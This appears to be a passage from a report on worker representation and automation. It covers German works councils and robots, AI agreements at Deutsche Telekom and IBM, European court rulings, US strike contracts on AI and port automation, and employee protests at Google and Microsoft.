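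About 12 per cent of the workers in the study left their plant within three years. In plants with a works council, workers whose plant had bought robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to have stayed than matched workers whose plant had not. Without a council, robots did not increase the chance of staying, and the chance of having a job anywhere fell by about 1 point. The fall was largest for workers aged 55 and over, at about 3 points, while younger workers who left these plants mostly found work elsewhere.

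Councils made no difference to the pay of production workers overall. But workers in routine manual jobs, which robots can most easily take over, earned about 3.5 per cent more with a council than without one. Their pay held steady, while similar workers in plants without councils had their pay cut. Councils cannot bargain over wages directly, but they can resist management's attempts to move workers to a lower pay grade.

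Findeisen and colleagues tested whether growth might explain the results by allowing for plant size and for investment in buildings and computer systems at the time of the robot purchase. The effect on staying at the plant then took longer to appear, but it was larger and less certain. Their margins of error are probably too narrow because they treated each matched pair of workers as independent. If a plant loses a big customer, for example, many of its workers may leave together.

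Works councils had the strongest effect on whether workers stayed at the plant in the quarter of plants where recruitment was easiest. Where labour was scarce, plants without councils kept their workers too, because replacing them would have been expensive. Councils therefore seem to matter most when workers have little bargaining power. The study covers years in which German employers were often short of staff, so councils might make a bigger difference in a recession.

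### Training, hiring and the people outside

Plants with councils trained more people when they bought robots. In the years before the purchase, the share of staff in training was about 5 percentage points higher than in similar plants without councils, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 14.5 points around the time of the purchase, then fell back to 7. Staff in simple jobs, who usually get little training, benefited about as much as skilled staff. Belloc and colleagues likewise found more training and slightly fewer dismissals above the Italian threshold of 15 employees, with no change in total employment. This fits the view that firms and workers share the gains from automation better than the view that firms automate to escape high wages.

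This security for existing staff may have left fewer openings for newcomers. Findeisen and colleagues found that, around the time they bought robots, plants with councils hired about seven fewer people in the first half of the year, when the average plant hired 14. Total employment did not differ, because the plants with councils had kept more of their existing staff. Someone looking for a first factory job might therefore have done better near a plant without a council.

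An earlier study, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and two co-authors, 2021), found a similar split in German regions from 1994 to 2014. Robots did not increase the risk that existing manufacturing workers would lose their jobs, and many of these workers moved to different tasks at the same employer. Manufacturing employment fell because firms created fewer jobs for young people entering the labour market, but job growth in service industries made up for the losses.

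The study also found that robots reduced employment mainly in regions where unions were weak. If strong unions had only shifted job losses from their members to newcomers, total losses should have been about the same everywhere. Perhaps retraining allowed unionised plants to grow. But regions with strong unions have other advantages, such as successful car makers, so this comparison has a selection problem too.

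Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2021) found that unions widened the gap between protected and unprotected workers when technology changed in industry, although not all of this effect appeared as higher unemployment. Some of the people shut out of industrial jobs may have taken service jobs, which often pay less.

Better-paid staff may also bear part of the cost. In a shorter article published later in 2025, Findeisen and colleagues reported that works councils limited the earnings gains that non-production staff, such as engineers and office workers, made when a plant bought robots, which kept pay within the plant more equal. A council's composition may affect how hard it presses for such results. According to the University of Bonn's *Works councils* (2025), economists at Bonn and Princeton found that blue-collar council members represented employees more effectively than white-collar members.

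Employment records do not show whether the remaining jobs became harder. Böckler Impuls (2024), a magazine from the German unions' research foundation, reported on a 2023 survey of more than 3,700 works councils and their public-sector equivalents. New digital technology had not led to larger job losses in the short term. It had made work easier in some workplaces and increased the pressure in others. All the workplaces had councils, so the survey cannot show whether the pressure would have been worse without them.

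## AI in companies that have works councils

Most office AI falls under the monitoring rule, so German employers normally need their works council's consent to introduce it. But only about a third of councils take part while management is still planning a new system. By the time the others join in, the company may already have chosen a product.

### How early councils take part

The most detailed figures come from two telephone surveys by the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded institute in Berlin that studies digitalisation. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports the results from 385 German firms in 2024 and 440 in 2025. All had a works council and at least 50 employees, and the sample overrepresented large firms and industries likely to use AI. Interviewers spoke to a manager at every firm, but to a council member at only 224 firms in 2024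 and 233 in 2025.

Between the two surveys, the share of firms regularly using AI rose from 50 to 62 per cent, while councils' involvement in new technology hardly changed. In 2025, 53 per cent of councils took part in introducing new technology, 44 per cent in monitoring its use and 35 per cent in planning it.

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack report that managers routinely involve the works council in about half of the firms, while councils in the other half have to fight for rights that the law already gives them. Detlef Gerst of the metalworkers' union IG Metall likewise reported that 45 per cent of councils took no part in projects to transform their companies.

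The share of council members who said management had told them enough to understand the AI in use rose from 25 to 37 per cent, and the share with enough training rose from 42 to 57 per cent. But only 17 per cent of councils had used the 2021 right to an outside expert on AI, compared with 16 per cent a year earlier. One obstacle may be the definition of AI, which can determine whether the employer has to pay for an expert. Twenty-eight per cent of council members said they disputed the definition with management. Unions also told the OECD that employers prefer their own specialists, who cost less and take less time.

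The number of firms with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 to 31 between the two surveys. The surveys covered partly different firms, which could explain some of the increase, but the number also rose, from 2 to 12, among the 160 firms that answered both. Only about 13 per cent of the councils interviewed in 2025 have such an agreement, though some of the others have general agreements on IT systems that also cover AI.

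### Why the surveys cannot show the councils' effect

About three-quarters of the managers and 62 per cent of the council members thought that AI raised productivity. In 2025 the interviewers asked managers at firms that had seen such gains how the firms used them. Of these firms, 82 per cent improved products or reduced errors, 70 per cent cut overtime, 68 per cent created more demanding jobs, 47 per cent made work less intense and 40 per cent cut staff. About a third of managers reported that AI had led to job losses, but none reported massive losses.

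heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, a report on the German edition of the study, says that Krzywdzinski sees the results as support for the European approach to digitalisation. He accepts that consulting the council can slow a new system down, but thinks the time is well spent.

The surveys cannot show whether councils kept job losses small, because they included no firms without one. If 60 per cent of similar firms without councils had turned their gains into staff cuts, the 40 per cent would suggest that councils protected jobs. If only 30 per cent had done so, the same 40 per cent would suggest that councils did not help, or that firms with councils had more expensive staff to replace. Even if the surveys had included firms without councils, the selection problem that complicates the robot studies would remain.

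Comparing the two worlds of codetermination within the sample is a little more informative. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that employees accepted AI more readily where the council was involved, and heise online reports fewer complaints there that the new systems had made work more stressful. But managers who want AI to replace staff have more reason to keep the council out than managers who want to make jobs easier, so the council's involvement might reflect what management already intended. The same doubt applies to the OECD's finding that employers who consult workers are more likely to report that AI improved productivity and working conditions, and those employers were also judging their own results.

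### Risk classes at Deutsche Telekom and IBM

Deutsche Telekom's *KI Manifest* (2022) is one of the best-documented works agreements on AI. The company signed it with its group works council, which represents staff across all its German subsidiaries. Few works councils have such good conditions. Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-centered AI through employee participation* that nearly 80 per cent of the workforce belonged to a union and that the German state still owned almost a third of the shares.

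Under the manifesto, the company must write a profile of each AI system that affects employees. The profile covers the data the system uses, the conclusions it may draw by itself, the plans for checking its quality in operation, and a proposed risk class. The two sides had not defined the classes when they signed, so they agreed to do so based on tests of five systems already in use. A joint expert group with four members from each side supervises this work. Each side must vote as a block, so neither can win by persuading one member of the other. The group makes recommendations on high-risk systems and gives its own rating of a system if the company and the council disagree about it.

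IBM's German subsidiary has had a similar agreement since 2020. Seibold and Grasy (2022), in *KI verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen*, trace it to 2019, when IBM wanted to introduce a worldwide AI system that advised managers on employees' pay rises. Talks about a pilot agreement for that system were sometimes slow and difficult, and the works council concluded that it needed general rules for all future AI systems.

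| Level | Deutsche Telekom | IBM Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no potential to harm employees; no separate rules | No monitoring of behaviour or performance; the council reviews the system and the company lists it on the intranet |
| 2 | Some potential for harm, such as less freedom to make decisions; the company must be open about the system and assess its effects | Low risk, such as information that only the employee and their manager see; same procedure as level 1 |
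| 3 and 4 | Regular or significant potential for harm, such as sensors that record behaviour; approval in advance or a ban | Medium or high risk; detailed written rules for each system |
| 5 | Unacceptable, such as monitoring that affects pay; the council refuses unless tests rule this out | Very high risk, such as a system that decides on individual personnel matters; banned |

The top risk level comes closest to giving employees a say in whether the company automates a task. IBM's managers resisted it for a long time because it amounted to a ban on certain systems. IBM's council also assigns the risk level itself, using the company's answers to a set list of questions. Its chair, Frank Remers, told Seibold and Grasy that the council has the deciding vote if the two sides disagree about whether a program counts as AI. This rule settles the kind of dispute over definitions that more than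 a quarter of the councils in the Weizenbaum survey reported.

By late 2022, however, IBM had introduced no high-risk AI in Germany, so the council had not needed the ban. The ban may have discouraged managers from proposing such systems, or they may have had no plans for any. Council members at Deutsche Telekom also told Haipeter and colleagues that they had rarely used their veto, and that when they did, it was often because of a misunderstanding. The study relies on company documents and interviews with council members, so it cannot show whether managers held back proposals or the council was easily satisfied.

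Management benefits from these rules too. Deutsche Telekom's council used to negotiate a separate agreement for each new program. Now it concentrates on systems that depart from the general rules, which lets the company introduce the others faster.

### Monitoring, jobs and later changes

The strictest rules in Deutsche Telekom's manifesto limit what the company may use AI to learn about employees. It must not use AI to analyse or influence their emotions, assign character traits to them, or infer their political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation. It may not use data it collected without permission. A person must make any decision that significantly affects an employee, and employees can ask for a review if a system's conclusions affect them.

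These limits on monitoring also narrow the choice of products. If a call-centre program judges callers and staff by their tone of voice, the company cannot use the part that analyses staff. The manifesto requires the company to apply the agreed quality criteria when it buys or develops a system. Most councils in the Weizenbaum survey become involved later than that.

The manifesto contains no job guarantee. It lists good work and social acceptability among its quality criteria, and says new business models are expected to create employment. Haipeter and colleagues add that managers must disclose what they want to achieve with a new system, so the council can respond to planned savings before they happen. They also cite studies of wearable devices and digital assistance systems in warehouses and factories, where firms automated work and councils won limits on performance monitoring while accepting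 the labour savings as the basis of the compromise.

Agreements on AI also need rules for later changes, because a supplier's update can alter what a program does. The manifesto provides for checks under fixed rules and whenever there is good reason. Works councils can demand an extra check if a system seems to be developing badly or managers appear to be using it in ways the two sides have not agreed on. Employees can report such use to the council or the expert group without risking their jobs.

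### A recruiting program with four criteria

In 2024 Deutsche Telekom had about 4,000 unfilled posts. Recruiters needed six working days to draw up a shortlist and another 40 or so to choose someone, and candidates were losing patience. Management decided to introduce Eightfold, an AI system that reads job advertisements and CVs and scores how well each candidate fits the job. *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (Bargmann 2025), a study for the unions' research foundation, describes the pilot agreement that the group works council signed early in 2024 after 20 days of negotiations.

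Under the agreement, the software compares candidates by job title, work experience, education and skills. It also stores details such as age, sex and disability, but may not use them for matching or forecasts. When recruiters make the final decision, they apply any rules that favour internal applicants, women or disabled people. The supplier may train the AI only on anonymised data.

An exemption weakens the rule on monitoring. The rule states that the system is not meant to monitor individuals' performance or behaviour, but the next sentence exempts the analysis of skills and the forecasts based on it. Managers can see an overview of their team that includes the risk of people leaving and the likely effect of losing them. Bargmann points out that a personnel system exists to evaluate staff, so a complete ban would make little sense. He thinks it is more useful to specify who can see which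 data, for what purpose and for how long.

According to Bargmann, the company must review the pilot continuously, survey users and give the council the results. The council also receives a summary of the yearly audits in which outside examiners test the software for bias. Permanent use requires an evaluation and new negotiations, in which the council could in theory demand the removal of the whole system. Bargmann doubts that a conciliation committee would support this demand, because the system is so large.

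This agreement covers the workings of an AI system in more detail than most. It is less clear how much the council changed the software, because Eightfold's matching model always compares the same four criteria. The council may have locked in an existing design rather than changed it. Even so, the supplier cannot extend the matching to performance ratings, for example, without new talks.

The final human decision may also matter less than it seems. Giovanni Suriano, who chairs the council's IT committee, told Bargmann that recruiters were working with the old and new systems at once while management expected the same efficiency. Recruiters might therefore accept the AI's suggestions without checking them. Bargmann adds that people who have changed careers may never reach a recruiter, because the software looks for the closest match. He expects recruiters to keep their jobs for the foreseeable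 future, since people still have to decide, but thinks the system will drastically reduce their work.

Suriano also said that management sometimes told the council a change was technically impossible when the supplier offered it under a different licence. A council that talks to suppliers directly can find options that managers do not know about, much as the union in Örebro found alternatives once it had its own investigators. But international groups can test a system abroad first and then tell the German council that it is too late for special rules. Bargmann says that companies with headquarters in Germany do this too.

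Other councils would struggle to copy these methods. A 2026 guide by the Gemeinsame Arbeitsstelle RUB/IGM, a joint office of the Ruhr University in Bochum and IG Metall, notes that they depend on Deutsche Telekom's organisational structures. The IBM council had three software developers in its negotiating group. At Siemens, which also develops AI, Haipeter and colleagues found that the council was still responding to systems only after the company had introduced them.

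### Courts on employers who went ahead

Employee representatives can go to court if an employer introduces AI without involving them. In the best-known German case, a medical technology manufacturer let its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The works council asked the Hamburg labour court for an injunction to ban it (Fingerle and Schubert 2024). According to the law firm Littler, employees used ChatGPT in a web browser and paid for any account themselves, and the company published guidelines on its intranet.

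The court refused the injunction in January 2024. According to SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, the court found that the guidelines concerned how people did their work, which is not subject to codetermination, and that a private account was not equipment the employer could use to monitor staff.

The ruling probably does not extend far beyond private accounts, because the monitoring rule would cover accounts the company bought and could check. Where the rule applies, *Workplace transformation* (2026), a guide from the law firm Freshfields, says the full procedure can take from a few weeks to several months.

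French companies with more than 50 employees must inform and consult their council, the *comité social et économique*, before they introduce new technology. The council cannot veto a system, but a judge can suspend it until the consultation is over. According to Ogletree Deakins, one company told its council in January 2024 about new programs that used AI. The council complained that the company had started using them before receiving the council's opinion. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French legal weekly, reports that the employer replied that it was only testing them.

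The court in Nanterre rejected this defence on 14 February 2025. According to the law firm CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, some of the programs had been in use for several months, so the judge treated the pilot as a first stage of implementation. The court suspended the programs until the consultation ended and, according to Ogletree Deakins, fined the company.

On 15 July 2025, the court in Créteil suspended generative AI at two publishers in the Infopro Digital group, whose magazines include *L'Usine Nouvelle* and *Le Moniteur*. According to *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement by the journalists' union SNJ, the judge thought the technology was likely to affect working conditions in the press. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* calls this the first such ruling to rely expressly on the introduction of new technology.

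Sometimes a lawsuit alone is enough to stop a system temporarily. In September 2025, CS Group France told its council that it would introduce two programs for managing employees' skills (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026). The council asked for a formal consultation and an expert, and sued in November. The company suspended both programs before the judge ruled.

French courts do not require consultation on every AI tool. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* reports that in February 2026 the Paris court ruled that a company did not have to consult its council about Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. Freshfields writes that judges consider how much a system changes working conditions, how many people it affects and whether it is a long-term project. Some judges have exempted small, optional trials.

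A French employer can go ahead once the council has given its opinion, even a negative one, so the suspensions mainly protect the council's chance to influence a system before people depend on it. A German employer cannot go ahead on the council's opinion alone if the monitoring rule applies.

### Staff cuts despite a council

Neither country's rules let a council stop a company from replacing staff with AI. In Germany the company may have to negotiate a social plan, and Freshfields says this can apply even without job losses if AI takes over decisions and starts giving employees instructions. The firm recommends using these plans to pay for retraining, which may cost less than severance pay and hiring new people.

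Lufthansa, which has works councils, announced in September 2025 that it would cut 4,000 administrative jobs by 2030, most of them in Germany. The airline cited digitalisation and AI, but also a wish to stop different parts of the group from duplicating work, so the figure does not show how many jobs AI will replace. Rules like Deutsche Telekom's would not have given Lufthansa's employee representatives a veto over the cuts, because such rules call for each AI system to be assessed separately for the harm it could do to the people who work with it.

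## Bargaining over AI without codetermination rights

Workers in the United States and Britain have no equivalent of the German works council's right to hold up a monitoring system until it agrees. They can win rules on AI only through a union that persuades or forces the employer to sign a contract. American law makes an employer bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, but if talks deadlock, the employer can usually impose its last offer, and the union's main response is to strike. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding, so a union there depends even more on its members' willingness to take industrial action.

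American screenwriters, actors and dockworkers have all won detailed clauses on AI or automation since 2023, and all of them went on strike first.

### Screenwriters

In the spring of 2023 the Writers Guild of America asked the film studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts or supply the source material for them. It also wanted to stop studios from training AI on writers' work. By the Guild's account, the studios' bargaining body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), rejected this and offered an annual meeting about new technology. The writers then went on strike for 148 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). AI was one of their reasons, along with pay and shrinking writing staffs.

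Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* reprints the Guild's summary of the deal, but the headline is misleading because studios may still use AI. The contract stops them from treating AI output as a writer's work. This affects writers' pay because a rewrite costs a studio less than a new script, and a writer who adapts someone else's story may have to share the credit, on which later payments depend.

Suppose a studio pays writers $100,000 for a script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the clause, it could use AI to generate a weak first draft for next to nothing, hire a writer to fix it, and save almost $60,000. Under the contract, the writer gets the same pay, credit and rights as if there had been no AI draft, so the studio saves nothing on the fee.

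The company must also tell writers if material it gives them came from AI, and it cannot make them use AI programs. Writers may use AI themselves if the company agrees. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, and the Guild only reserved the right to argue that they could not. The 2023 contract also requires studios to employ a minimum number of writers on most television series, even if AI speeds up the work. This clause does not mention AI, but it may protect more jobs than any of the others.

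The disclosure rule is hard to enforce. A writer who suspects that a story outline came from a chatbot can take the case to arbitration, but the studio holds the evidence.

The next contract took only about three weeks to negotiate, according to Fortune (2026). WGA (2026) adds one new duty on AI. A studio must notify the Guild if it licenses scripts, for money, to a company outside its own group to train an AI system that is commercially available to the public and creates new material. The Guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence and any payment, but it cannot block the licence or claim a share. A studio does not have to notify the Guild if it trains a model on its own scripts for its own use. The Guild could still ask about such training at the confidential meetings on AI, which studios must hold at least twice a year if the Guild requests them.

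The Guild gained more on health insurance. Studios' contributions rose from 13 to 16.25 per cent of writers' pay and will reach 16.75 per cent in May 2027. The contract also runs for four years instead of the usual three, so the rules on AI will probably stay the same until May 2030.

### Actors

The studios and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, disagreed about what the studios had offered before the actors' strike in July 2023. The union said the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day, and use the scans for ever without asking again. The studios' bargaining group, the AMPTP, replied that its proposal limited each scan to the film that had hired the actor and required consent and separate negotiations for any other use.

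The strike ended after 118 days with a contract that regulates digital replicas, computer-generated copies of an actor's voice or likeness. A studio that scans an actor it employs must give 48 hours' notice and a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. It needs the actor's consent and must pay for the days the actor would have spent performing the scenes in person. A studio also needs consent to build a replica from old footage, but the contract sets no minimum payment for this. The contract makes exceptions for satire and biographical films, among others, and for editing that leaves a scene substantially as the actor performed it. Studios cannot count replicas toward the number of background actors they must hire each day.

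A famous actor can refuse to be scanned and still get the part, but a background actor who refuses may expect the studio to hire somebody else. SAG-AFTRA (2023) reports that 78 per cent of voters accepted the deal, on a turnout of 38 per cent.

Consent also does little to protect actors who are not themselves copied. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the federal labour board over the game *Fortnite*, which used AI to give Darth Vader the voice of the late James Earl Jones. Jones's family had agreed, but the union complained that a subsidiary of Epic Games, the game's maker, had replaced the work of living voice actors without notice or bargaining.

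Video-game performers were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025. The companies said they had offered consent and fair pay to everyone under the contract. The union said the offer did not protect all performers. It was particularly worried about those who supply a character's movements, because companies might treat their recordings as just data. The resulting contract requires disclosure and consent for replicas. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike, so that companies cannot keep producing dialogue with replicas of striking actors.

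The 2026 film contract deals more fully with synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that do not copy any particular actor. In 2023 studios agreed only to notify the union and bargain if they used one in place of a human actor. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, they have now agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly", and producers must show that a synthetic performer brings "significant additional value". Union leaders expect this test, together with an arbitration clause, to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases, RedShark News reports. But the two sides did not define "significant additional value", so arbitrators may have to.

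### Dockworkers

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), whose members work in ports from Maine to Texas, began by refusing any automation or semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive. The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), said it only wanted to use equipment that the existing contract already allowed. USMX argued in *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) that most ports had no spare land and could grow only by stacking containers more densely. It said new yard cranes at one terminal had nearly doubled the number of containers and raised the workforce from about 600 people a day to nearly 1,200. USMX did not say how many of those containers would otherwise have provided work for dockworkers at other ports.

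A three-day strike in October 2024 led to an agreement on pay. The union broke off the next round of talks over semi-automated equipment, and the two sides signed a contract in March 2025.

USMX's *Master Contract*, which runs until 30 September 2030, forbids fully automated terminals and equipment. It defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so the ban may not cover a terminal where one person watches many machines on a screen. The contract also forbids remote-controlled cranes for loading and unloading ships. Cranes that stack containers in the yard may be remote-controlled, but the operator must control the horizontal and vertical movement of the cargo. Each new yard crane needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

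An employer that wants other new technology must write to the union before buying it. The letter must describe the effects on safety and productivity, propose staffing levels, and certify that the employer has not yet bought the technology. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle the remaining issues. After that the dispute must go to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearings. The whole process could take about seven months plus the hearings. Minor changes that do not affect staffing or hours can skip it if both sides agree.

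This amounts to codetermination by contract. Unlike the German monitoring rule, it also covers technology that records nothing about people. It applies before the purchase, when the employer can still choose a different system, whereas most German councils become involved later.

In return, the union accepted looser limits on semi-automated equipment. The previous contract, as Fortune (2024) quotes it, barred such equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and protection for workers. Employers now have more freedom to expand it, and in exchange they guarantee union jobs tied to the machines, according to FreightWaves' *Port employers follow ILA, praise Trump for new union contract, avoiding strike*.

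An appendix to the contract explains how a person can stay at the controls in a densely packed yard. Skilled operators can work with two-inch gaps between containers if they have cameras, position sensors and systems that stop the load from swinging. Employers promised to research and use such aids, which resemble the lathes that Rosenbrock's team designed around a machinist's skill.

The contract also continues a much older bargain over containers. Once shippers packed their goods into containers inland, dockworkers lost the work of handling each crate and sack. In 1960 arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay between 35 cents and a dollar a ton on containers that union members had not packed or unpacked. Employers still pay royalties like these, which add to wages and help fund health care, so union members have shared in the savings from containers for more than 60 years.

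If an independent audit finds that an employer has broken the technology rules, the employer must pay $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. The union may stop work if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation.

In April 2025, a month after the signing, union members in Norfolk, Virginia, found new semi-automated cranes being installed without notice, according to WHRO's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia, CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025). The terminal operator was bound by the contract but said it could not comply because the Virginia Port Authority was buying and installing the cranes. The Authority had set up the operator because state law does not let state agencies bargain with unions. The union sued the Authority. Chirls's *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in February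 2026, mainly on technical grounds, and that the union may file it again. The case shows that a contract with the employer is of limited use if someone else buys the machines.

On the West Coast, a different union, the ILWU, had earlier agreed to let managers introduce new technology without consulting it. Californian ports then brought in driverless vehicles that eliminated hundreds of jobs, Fortune reports. The union has since regained some influence through political pressure. The Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that this pressure has slowed automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach, where the unofficial view is that a terminal needs the union's support to get a project past the port commission. The union has also claimed work that new software creates. In November 2025, ILWU Local 63 won an arbitration ruling that its clerks, not other staff, must apply the codes that group containers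 in one terminal's yard-planning system.

### Few bans and many conditions

The table sorts the main clauses by the four decisions.

| Decision | Writers | Actors | East Coast dockworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to automate | No ban on AI | Studios must justify synthetic performers | No fully automated terminals or remote-controlled ship cranes until 2030 |
| Which system | Writers need not use AI programs | No limits on the software | Operators must control the movements of new yard cranes |
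| How work is organised | Minimum number of writers on most series | Minimum number of background actors, not counting replicas | At least one operator for each new yard crane at busy times |
| The terms | Full pay and credit for work on AI drafts; notice of some training licences | Consent and pay for replicas | Training, and staffing levels agreed before purchase |

Only the dockworkers' contract bans a type of machine altogether. Employers probably gave up little by accepting the ban, since USMX had not asked for full automation. The conditions on pay, credit and staffing may matter more, because they reduce what an employer saves by replacing people. A studio with an AI draft and a port with a remote-controlled yard crane still have to pay for a person's work, so they have less reason to buy technology whose only advantage is saving on wages.

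### Workers outside these contracts

Together, these contracts cover at most about 217,000 people, or roughly one in 700 American wage and salary workers. Estimates for the dockworkers range from 25,000 to 45,000, the Guild had about 11,500 members on strike in 2023, and SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, many of whom seldom work.

Most other Americans have no union to bargain for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) reports that unions represented 11.2 per cent of workers, including those who benefit from a contract without joining. In the private sector, 5.9 per cent of workers were union members. Membership was 13.6 per cent in transport and warehousing, but 1.3 per cent in professional and technical services, 1.2 per cent in insurance and 0.8 per cent in finance. Unions are therefore weakest in the kinds of office where AI can already do much of the work.

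British unions reach more people. They had 6.6 million members in 2025, or 22.4 per cent of employees, according to Workplace Journal's *Total UK union membership rises to 6.6 million in 2025* (2026). Brightmine's *Trade union membership grows to 6.6 million* adds that employers set pay for about 40 per cent of jobs with reference to a collective agreement. That figure comes from a survey that also counts agreements with workers' committees, and an agreement on pay may contain nothing about technology. A British employer can also refuse to bargain until a union wins recognition. In July 2024 the GMB union lost a recognition vote at Amazon's Coventry warehouse by 28 votes, so the company still did not have to negotiate with it, including about scanners.

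Klarna, a Swedish payments company with many American and British customers, shows what can happen in customer service when workers have no say. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna relied heavily on agents employed by outside firms, so a union at one of those firms would have had no contract with Klarna, which chose the software.

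In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, and it planned to offer the new staff flexible remote work. Acemoglu and Restrepo had used automated customer service as their example of so-so automation, and Klarna corrected part of its mistake itself. The agents who had lost work got no right to retraining or to the new jobs.

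Office workers with a new union can get a little more. About 300 video-game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, won recognition in 2023 after Microsoft agreed to stay neutral while they organised. Their contract, which they ratified in 2025, requires the company to notify the union if AI may affect their work and to bargain over the effects if the union asks, but it leaves the choice of AI system to Microsoft.

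### Insiders and costs

Critics object that such clauses protect people who already have good jobs and leave everyone else worse off. The dockworkers' wage scale gives this objection some support. In the contract's first year, a new dockworker earned $27 an hour and an experienced one $45. By October 2029 the rates will be $30 and $63, so newcomers will start at less than half the top rate. They can reach the top rate after four years, but only years with at least 800 hours of work count, so someone who gets only occasional shifts could stay on the lower rates much longer.

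Shippers and consumers may also pay more. California Insider's *Automation Could Make or Break New US Port Strike Agreement* cites industry experts who blame the union's resistance for inefficient terminals, and employers say American ports are falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. During the talks Dennis Daggett, the ILA's executive vice president, replied that semi-automated cranes were a way to eliminate jobs, not to raise productivity. The consultancy McKinsey found in 2018 that automated ports had cut operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent but were 7 to 15 per cent less productive than conventional ones, which gives the union's case some support. On those figures, full automation would mainly save labour and would not move goods faster, although cheaper handling could still lower shipping prices.

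The objection about insiders is weaker for staffing rules than for a promise not to dismiss anyone. A port that must put an operator on each crane still needs one after the present operators retire, so a younger worker can take over the job. Writers and actors move from project to project, and the rules on AI apply to someone's first job as well as to a veteran's. Outsiders lose if higher costs lead studios to make fewer films or if production moves to companies that have not signed the contracts. When the writers approved their 2026 deal, Michele Mulroney, president of the Guild's western branch, was already speaking of "industry contraction", Screen Daily reports.

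The dockworkers' contract settles staffing before an employer buys a machine, so it should also reduce hold-up. But the contract expires in 2030 and a yard crane can last more than 20 years, so an employer that buys one in 2029 knows the union can reopen staffing a year later.

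## Engineers' objections inside technology and AI companies

Few engineers at technology companies have a union contract, but their employers depend on their skills. Since 2018 some of them have used that leverage to oppose military and surveillance work. Like the Lucas engineers, they want a say in what their employer's technology is for. The Lucas engineers proposed new products, while today's objectors mostly want to stop their employer from selling an existing product for a particular use, because the same AI model can serve a hospital or an army. They are usually trying to protect people outside the company, not their own jobs.

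### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. The following spring, employees sent a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) show that they demanded that Google cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also warned that the work would damage Google's brand and its ability to recruit.

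More than 4,000 employees signed and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune (2018). More than 700 academics signed their own letter, according to The Intercept (2018). On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) reported that an email to the signatories began "Today was big".

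They had won less than they asked for. Google completed the contract, and the AI principles it published that month were narrower than a ban on warfare technology. Google promised not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms, but it could still do other military work. But in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a former research scientist, credits the principles with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018.

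In February 2025 Google removed both promises. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Unlike a German employer bound by a works agreement, Google's managers had made these promises on their own, so they could withdraw them without anyone else's agreement.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

In May 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had supplied Israel's armed forces with AI during the war in Gaza. It said it had so far seen no sign that they had used its technology to harm people there. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft fired employees who protested at company events. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former staff that takes its name from Microsoft's cloud service, said the company was also blocking internal emails containing words such as "Gaza". According to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*, 1,527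 employees signed the group's petition.

That August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's terms of service forbade such use, and the company opened a review. In September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the report and that Microsoft had switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Smith did not mention the protests. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without looking at a customer's data. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the protests, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said that most of the contract remained (Mednick and Burke, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*).

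Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged this in court. Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026).

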